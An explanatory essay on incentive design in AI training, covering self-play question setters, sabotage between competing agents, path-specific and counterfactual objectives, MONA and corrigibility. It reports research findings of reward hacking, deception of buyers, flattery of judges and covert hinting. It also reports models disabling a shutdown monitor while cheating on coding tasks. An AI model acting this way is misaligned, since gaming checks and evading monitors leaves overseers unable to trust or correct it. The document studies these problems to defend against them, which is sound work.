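In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) reward the setter with the negative of the solver's average score. After 500 training steps, their setter wrote a question about how project work differs between Montessori and traditional classrooms. After 1,000, it wrote a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank of air. In some runs the game degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense", although their example is a fault of the solver, which answered most requests in Python because one reward model favoured such answers. They added a quality score to both players' rewards and found that training could then continue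 more or less indefinitely. The quality score made little difference on a benchmark of everyday instructions, where the trained model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons with it and 40.1% without it.

A setter rewarded for the solver's failures gets the most reward from a question that nobody can answer. Many projects therefore give less reward, or none, for a question that the solver never gets right. Let s be the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to insert bugs into real software and repair them. For a bug that passes the validity checks, the setter's reward is −0.8 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics questions and sets the reward to 1 − 2|s − ½|.

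| Solve rate s | Paid for failure, 1 − s | Bug-setter | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

The bug-setter's reward seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible, but Wei and colleagues estimate s from only eight attempts, and a very hard bug will often defeat all eight. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

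1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)⁸]

which is highest when p is about 0.26. At p = 0.05 it is −0.28.

Two other systems also reward the setter most for questions that the solver gets right half the time. *SPICE* (2025) bases the setter's reward on the variance of the solver's results, and *WIST* (2026) uses a reward that falls as the solver's success rate moves away from 50% in either direction.

### Invalid and ambiguous questions

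Rewarding intermediate success most excludes hopeless questions only if the program can identify correct answers. R-Zero has no answer key. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so s measures how much the solver's answers agree. Suppose the setter asks how many days there are from Monday to Friday. If half of the solver's answers are 4 and half are 5, s is 0.5 and the setter gets the maximum reward, even though the question has no single right answer.

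R-Zero trains the solver only on questions where between three and seven of ten answers agree. Huang and colleagues say this filter also implicitly controls quality, because very low agreement often means that a question is badly posed. But the share of majority answers that matched GPT-4o's, which they treated as correct, fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Over the same three rounds, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 49.1, then fell to 46.5 after a fourth.

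The filter makes matters worse. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol judge 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, 27.6% were valid, which implies that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The filter discards questions on which the solver's answers mostly agree, and its answers tend to agree on clear questions.

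To measure the damage from invalid questions, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the other. The model averaged 46.5 after training on the set with invalid questions and 49.9 after training on the repaired set. It had scored 46.2 before training, so the invalid questions removed nearly all of the benefit.

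In these figures, the share of invalid questions grows during training, as one would expect if the reward favours them. The reward may not be the only cause, because a model that attempts harder questions may also make more mistakes in writing them.

Ambiguity also does damage when a computer supplies the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a setter write short Python programs and a solver predict what they would print. The setter earned 1 − s. A check admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and printed the same thing twice. Without the check, the setter produced programs whose output depended on such things as the random order in which Python stores some data. The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language where every program has exactly one output. The accuracies were:

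| Solver's reward | Python, with check | Python, no check | Toy language, with check | Toy language, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| For correct predictions | 0.71 | 0.002–0.006 | 0.61 | 0.50–0.58 |
| For predictions that agree with each other | 0.67 | 0.002–0.007 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.18–0.38 |

With the check, even a solver rewarded only for agreement learned to predict correctly. Without it, none of the rewards tested worked in Python. A solver rewarded for correct predictions collapsed in Python but stayed near its starting level in the toy language, so ambiguity seems to explain the collapse. A solver rewarded for agreement got worse in both languages because it could earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. The setter was rewarded for the solver's failures in every run, so the experiment does not show how many of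 the ambiguous programs it would have written without that reward.

Letting through even a small share of the programs that fail the check can matter. Pu and colleagues also tested this with a solver rewarded for agreement. When 5% of the failing programs got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test questions held up until the share was much larger, so a developer who watched only those tests would have noticed the problem late.

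### Validity checks

The right check depends on the kind of task. For bugs, Wei and colleagues run the software's tests. The tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail once the bug is in. If the setter changed several files, undoing the change to any one of them must make at least one failing test pass, so the setter can't pad a bug with irrelevant changes. The setter gets −1 for a bug that fails any check and −0.8 for a valid bug that nobody can fix.

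For questions that no program can check, *SPICE* takes the answers from real documents that the solver does not see. *WIST* does the same with web pages and gives invalid questions a negative reward.

R-Quest, the method that Li and colleagues propose, first trains the solver to reply "INVALID" to faulty questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. During self-play, the solver judges each new question nine times. If more than half of the replies reject it, the setter receives a negative reward equal to one half minus the share of rejections. After ten rounds, R-Quest raised the model's mathematics average by 5.8 points, while R-Zero lowered it by 11.6. The method still needs a stronger model at the start, and an invalid question that the solver fails to reject can still earn the setter a reward.

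Developers can also stop rewarding the setter when the solver fails. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the bug-setter only for passing the validity checks, the solver did almost as well as with the full reward. They suggest that the setter can learn little about how to write a better bug from a single noisy solve rate. Training on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs did worse, so having the setter keep producing new bugs still helped. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the setter based on where a task moves the solver.

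### Valid tasks that teach little

A task can pass every validity check and still be useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a setter to write theorems that would help a solver prove about 3,300 target theorems. The setter wrote them in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every proof. It earned nothing for a theorem that the solver never proved or that was among the easiest 30%, and 1 − s for any other.

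In a long run with this reward alone, the setter drifted towards long, convoluted theorems. Fewer than 10% of the target theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B", but over 80% of the setter's theorems eventually did. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these theorems, which gave it more to train on but did not help it prove the targets.

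Bailey and colleagues prevented the drift by multiplying the setter's reward by a score from a frozen model, which judged whether each theorem was simple and relevant to a target. They estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with this judge and 65.5% without it. The difference is modest, since they treat anything under 1.1 points with caution. Both versions beat training without a setter. They also beat training with a setter that never trained, because the solver soon mastered all of that setter's theorems.

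Repetition is another way for valid tasks to become useless. R-Zero subtracts a penalty from the setter's reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch:

reward = max(0, 1 − 2|s − ½| − cluster size / batch size)

A program clusters the questions by comparing their wording. If 40 questions in a batch of 100 are really the same problem and share one cluster, each loses 0.4. If differences in wording split them into 22 clusters, the average loss is about 0.02. Li and colleagues found this kind of splitting in R-Zero's fifth round, where the most common type of question fell into 22 clusters and the top three types made up 59.5% of a sample. The differences in wording had lowered the measured repetition without making the problems more varied. R-Quest instead has a frozen model compare each question with eight others and gives no reward if any of them is the same kind of problem.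 A question passes about 43% of the time if a tenth of the batch is of its kind, and 6% of the time if three tenths are.

In theory, a capable enough setter could get the maximum reward while the solver learned nothing. Wei and colleagues describe a setter that writes a test which passes at random, whatever the solver does, with the probability that gives the setter the most reward. If the developer requires tests to give the same result each time, the setter can calculate a random-looking result from the text of the solver's code. A setter with less freedom could ask for multiplications and keep adding digits as the solver improves. Wei and colleagues argue that these strategies are possible but do not report their model using them. They recommend basing tasks on large amounts of real code and stopping self-play before the setter strays far from its original instructions.

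### Sabotage between competitors

The setter is supposed to make the solver fail, within limits, but an employer who has two workers compete for a bonus wants both to succeed. Each worker can win by doing better or by making the other do worse. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argued that when firms pay workers by comparison with one another, smaller differences in pay reduce uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. Some narrowing of pay within the group being compared is therefore efficient.

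A two-worker example with invented numbers shows why. Worker 1 puts in effort e₁ and sabotage s₁, and produces e₁ − s₂ plus some luck. Worker 2 does the same with the numbers exchanged. The worker who produces more wins the bonus. Suppose that worker 1 wins with probability

½ + [(e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂)]/100

A unit of sabotage helps as much as a unit of effort, because only the difference in output matters. Suppose that effort costs a worker e²/2 dollars and sabotage costs s² dollars, counting the risk of getting caught. With a bonus of $1,000, another unit of either is worth $10 to the worker, so each worker chooses e = 10 and s = 5. Both do the same, so each still wins half the time. If a unit of output is worth $30, the results per worker, after subtracting what effort and sabotage cost, are:

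| Bonus | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Net value | Net value if sabotage were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | $56 | $138 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 | $75 | $250 |
| $2,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 | $0 | $400 |
| $3,000 | 30 | 15 | 15 | −$225 | $450 |

The best bonus would be $3,000 if sabotage were impossible, but it is only $1,000 when workers can sabotage each other. A smaller bonus reduces sabotage, but it also reduces effort.

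The employer could instead pay each worker $10 for every unit they produce. Each would again choose an effort of 10, but neither would gain from sabotage, and the net value would be $250 per worker. But their pay would then depend on luck that affects everyone. A bad harvest lowers the pay of all fruit pickers on piece rates, whereas in a contest between them its effect cancels out. Paying everyone the same share of the total also removes the reason to sabotage a teammate, as with the language-model teams in *s³*, but each worker then receives only part of what their own effort adds.

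### Language-model agents as rivals

Language-model agents have behaved badly towards competitors, mostly verbally. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) made several agents compete and found aggressive language and deliberately negative reviews of opponents. Such a review is a mild form of sabotage, because it can lower a rival's standing without improving the reviewer's own work. Increasing the group from four agents to ten made little difference.

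*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, mentions agents that claimed false identities and manipulated a group in order to eliminate rivals. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a bidding contest in which agents that could rewrite their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. These agents took work away from rivals by deceiving the buyer, without interfering with the rivals' own work.

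*neuralFOMO* (2025) tests for envy more directly. A model chooses among four ways of dividing points between itself and another model. It chooses first with no information about the competition, then after learning whether it is ahead or behind, and finally after seeing what the other model chose. Suppose one option gives both models 8 points, and a second gives the chooser 6 and its rival 2. A model maximizing only its own total would take the first option, while one maximizing its lead would take the second, giving up 2 points to reduce its rival's score by 6. Eight models took the test, and envious behaviour appeared in some situations but not others.

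None of these examples involves an agent that learned from rank-based rewards to damage a competitor's work. The two-worker example suggests that this behavior can be expected when agents share files or tools, can easily affect each other's results, and earn much more for first place than for second. Giving each agent its own workspace, as *Spreadsheet-RL* does, makes sabotage harder, and scoring each agent against a fixed standard removes the gain from it.

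When agents must be compared, the choice of judge affects how they behave. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, a fair judge made the agents less aggressive. Letting the agents judge one another also helped, though some of their votes were competitive, and increasingly so in later rounds. A biased judge did not reduce the hostility, and several models began to flatter it.

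## Can an objective be rewritten so that lowering the comparator earns nothing?

If a designer cannot prevent an agent from influencing the comparator, they can change the score so that lowering the comparator earns nothing. One way is to ignore the agent's influence along a chosen causal path. Another is to base the comparator on what would have happened under some fixed policy. Neither method stops the agent from lowering the comparator by accident.

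### Ignoring one causal path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring each decision as if it had no influence along a chosen path in a causal diagram. Variables on that path take the values they would have had under a default decision.

The tutoring example needs three nodes: the tutor's decision D, the pupil's first score B and the tutor's pay U. One arrow runs from D to U, because the teaching affects the final score A and therefore the pay. Another path runs from D through B to U. The designer removes the arrow from D to B and fills in B from a default decision d₀:

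path-specific pay for d = A(d) − B(d₀)

| Decision | Final score | First score | Ordinary pay | Path-specific pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teaching, Tuesday test (default) | 70 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Ordinary teaching, Friday test | 70 | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Better teaching, Tuesday test | 74 | 50 | 24 | 24 |

The Friday test now pays no more than the default, so the tutor does best by teaching better. Here the school could get the same result by paying for the final score alone, because B(d₀) is the same for every decision. A path-specific objective achieves more than dropping the comparator when the variable on the removed path also affects what the agent ought to do.

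Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent plans as if it could not change the person's position, so it has no incentive to push and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. An agent that ignored the person's position entirely could not make this switch.

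The designer can set the default by simulating a trusted policy, by writing a rule for how that part of the world normally changes, or by holding it at its current value. The agent's decision must not affect the default, even indirectly, or the incentive to lower the comparator returns.

### When the agent is still learning its standard

Some agents learn their objective while already acting on it, so they can influence what it becomes, much as the tutor can influence the first score. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts whatever the parent says. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 for aiming to be a banker and 1 for aiming to be a doctor.

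| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent changes | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with either answer equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | The answer, if they disagree, but not the odds of each answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | The answer | Riggable |

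A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. It is unriggable if that average is the same under every policy. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment alone settle the reward function, so that the agent can only discover it:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and seen, and μ is a possible environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse need not hold. In the middle row of the table, suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The right answer then depends on which parent the child asks, so the environment alone doesn't settle it.

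An unriggable process can still lead to bad behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The process is unriggable because, whatever it chooses, the agent is equally likely to want white or black to win. But the agent chooses to be rewarded for the other side's win, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

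An agent with a riggable process may even choose an action that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the mother says banker, the father says doctor, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Asking the father would have been better for both a future banker and a future doctor, because it avoids that loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

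### Taking the standard from a counterfactual

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If a designer tells an agent to maximize whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time, the agent can write its own. If the instruction refers to what somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope. Formally, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines

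P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

where the sum runs over the histories that the default policy could have produced. The agent's real actions do not appear on the right-hand side.

The test used a gridworld where the agent could visit either parent, collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or collect a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

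| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

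When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary learner avoids asking, because while it remains undecided it counts half of the banker's reward, or 4.9 after the penalty for one move. The counterfactual learner goes straight to the stethoscope, because it already has the answer the mother would have given.

These results show that the agent no longer manipulates the standard, but not that the mother's answer was the right standard. The designer has to choose the standard in advance, because a process that people can revise while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. The designer also has to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Choosing a default is especially hard when the standard is a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences an AI system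 can change, and finds that each either tends to permit unwanted influence or is too cautious.

### Objections

When lowering the comparator earns nothing, the agent still has no reason to protect it and may lower it as a side effect. Suppose the tutor can run an intensive course that starts the night before the first test. It raises the final score to 76, but leaves the pupil so tired that the first score falls to 44. The path-specific pay is 76 − 50 = 26, the highest of any option, so the tutor chooses the course. The drop in the first score adds nothing to the tutor's pay, but a school comparing the recorded scores would see an improvement of 76 − 44 = 32.

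Farquhar and colleagues observed a side effect of this kind in a simulated recommender system that earned a reward for each click. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. When the researchers left effects that ran through users' preferences out of the objective, those preferences drifted less, with little change in accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. The method is therefore safe only for things the researchers call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them rarely do harm. The researchers say that stability is hard to prove.

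The designer may also draw the wrong diagram. If the school estimates B(d₀) by asking last year's teacher, and the tutor can talk to that teacher, the tutor can lower the estimate by a route the diagram omits. Even with a correct diagram, experiments may not provide the necessary numbers. Over several steps, the designer needs to know what would happen if the agent acted but one part of the world behaved as if it hadn't, and no real trial can show both at once. A simulator can calculate the answer, but without one the designer has to rely on further assumptions.

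Missing data can bring the original behaviour back. Farquhar and colleagues cite an argument by Armstrong and Gorman that an agent may systematically influence something without any incentive to do so, if that thing carries information about the agent's score. Suppose a music service wants its program to ignore any influence it has on listeners' tastes. In the service's records, playing jazz always makes people like jazz more and also teaches them the names of jazz musicians, and afterwards they click on more jazz. To apply the correction, the program must predict the clicks of somebody who has learned the names but whose tastes have not changed, but its records include no such person. The records fit equally well whether the extra clicks come from taste or from knowledge. If the program attributes them to taste, the correction works, but if it attributes them to knowledge, it goes on promoting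 jazz as before.

Removing a path can also remove influence that the designer wants. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained agents on two small signalling games. In one, a weak player can pretend to be strong to avoid an attack. Once the researchers removed the path from the player's signal to the opponent's decision, the player learned to signal honestly. In the other game, the player can earn reward only by telling a partner how to bet, and it learned nothing without the path from its signal to the partner's decision.

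A shield, tested for comparison, checks each new policy for deception and keeps the last safe one if the check fails. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. But the shield needed a safe policy to start from, and it checked every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

Harms objects that nobody can predict the results of a policy that a designer chose by ignoring a real causal link, and this objection applies here too. It is strongest when the missing link carries information to the agent, as in Harms's case, because the policy then receives an input the designer assumed it would never get. A path-specific objective removes a link from the agent to something else, so the policy still receives the inputs it was designed for, but its forecasts may be wrong. If the ice-cream agent pushes the person by accident, it fails to predict that the short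 path will be clear, but it recovers by looking at the person's actual position before its next move.

### Tests with language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *MONA* by training Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The tests are a standard the model sets for itself. A grader rewarded tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, often all with the same answer, and then programs that passed these tests without solving the problem.

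MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits each step only with its own reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, so writing easy tests earns nothing when a program later passes them. SCoRe's turn-by-turn credit protects a model's first answer in a similar way. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary training.

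MONA's main drawback is that an agent cannot learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see its value. It also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

Another test of MONA used a gridworld where an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more by first blocking a camera and then pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed that agents learn to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA. In a pilot where a learned model gave the approval, the agents still did not block the camera, but they did not learn the task well enough.

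Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, rewrites a goal so that people can still revise it while the agent is running. The agent can refuse any update at no cost, but its reward for an action is what the action would be worth if it refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

reward = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts

where Q is the expected return under the original goal. Suppose that reaching a target is worth 10, that the direct route triggers a shutdown request half the time, and that a detour to a button that blocks such requests costs 1.

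| Plan | Original goal | Rewritten goal, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Detour to the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

The agent now scores highest by taking the direct route and accepting shutdown. The shutdown may prevent it from reaching the target, but that no longer lowers its reward.

Hudson then gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the prompt described the rewritten goal. With that goal they still cheated in about 92% of cases, because it required them to accept shutdown but not to stop cheating. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the test shows that models can follow such a goal,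 but not that training would give them one.

### Simpler designs

A designer can often avoid counterfactuals altogether.

| Design | What it assumes | What it costs | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the comparator before the agent acts | The old value remains a fair standard | Later changes in conditions count as the agent's gains or losses | The agent can act before the measurement |
| Compute the comparator in an isolated copy | The agent cannot affect the copy | More computing and engineering | The copy uses something the agent wrote |
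| Score the agent's result alone | The result means something without a comparison | Luck and difficulty affect the score | The agent fakes the result |
| Replace the subtraction with a constraint | The designer can detect every violation | The agent may lose useful options | The agent finds a route that the constraint does not cover |

A current comparator can cancel outside changes that a fixed one misses, but the agent may be able to lower it. Suppose a school rewards a tutor for a pupil's latest score minus the pupil's first score in September, then buys textbooks that raise every score by 5. The tutor earns 5 more for no extra work. If the school instead subtracts the score of another class that takes the same test on the same day, the effect of the textbooks cancels, but the tutor could gain by hiding that class's books. The tutor couldn't interfere with a class in another town, though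 that class might differ from the pupil's own school in other ways.

In software, separate processes make isolation easier, as in *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a test of AI-written code for graphics processors. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured the effect of a wider set of protections on 13 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The protections included restricted file access, locked scoring code and checks on each step. They cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%.

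The most common of these exploits were skipping required steps and reading answers from nearby files, and most did not involve a comparator. But one model reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve its reported speedup without making the code faster. Exploits also became more common on harder versions of the tasks, rising from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a design that looks safe on easy tasks may not be safe on harder ones.

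Isolation does not help if the agent supplies the isolated copy's input. In another MONA experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. In the records, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model would make from it. The model in training could not alter the frozen copy, but it learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy's decisions followed the hints. This problem did not arise when approval came from a separate model that judged the summary itself.

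Scoring the result alone removes the comparator, but the agent can still fake the result. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, one agent left the checking program untouched but worked out how it tested the code and fitted the code to those conditions. *HPCAgent-Bench* makes this harder by drawing the inputs for the final grade from a secret seed. Its tests of ordinary processors also turned up two programs that had moved their work to a graphics processor. Scoring against a limit set by the hardware has the same weakness as using an absolute score. *CANN Bench* (2026) scores programs against such limits but still has to protect its timer, and Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of submissions to SOL-ExecBench, including some that had overridden the timing functions.

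A constraint can reduce sabotage without eliminating it. In the earlier effort example, A started at 20 and B at 12, and each of ten units of effort either added 1 to A or took 3 off B. Suppose the designer now asks for the highest possible A, provided that A − B is at least 20. Spending all ten units on A gives a margin of only 18, so the agent spends nine on A and one on B, finishing with A at 29 and B at 9. With plain subtraction, it spent four units on B. If the designer instead forbids lowering B below 12, the agent puts all its effort into A, but this works only if the ban covers every way of lowering B. In Hudson's example, an agent that has the original goal but is forbidden to refuse shutdown takes the detour to the button, because 9 is more than 5.
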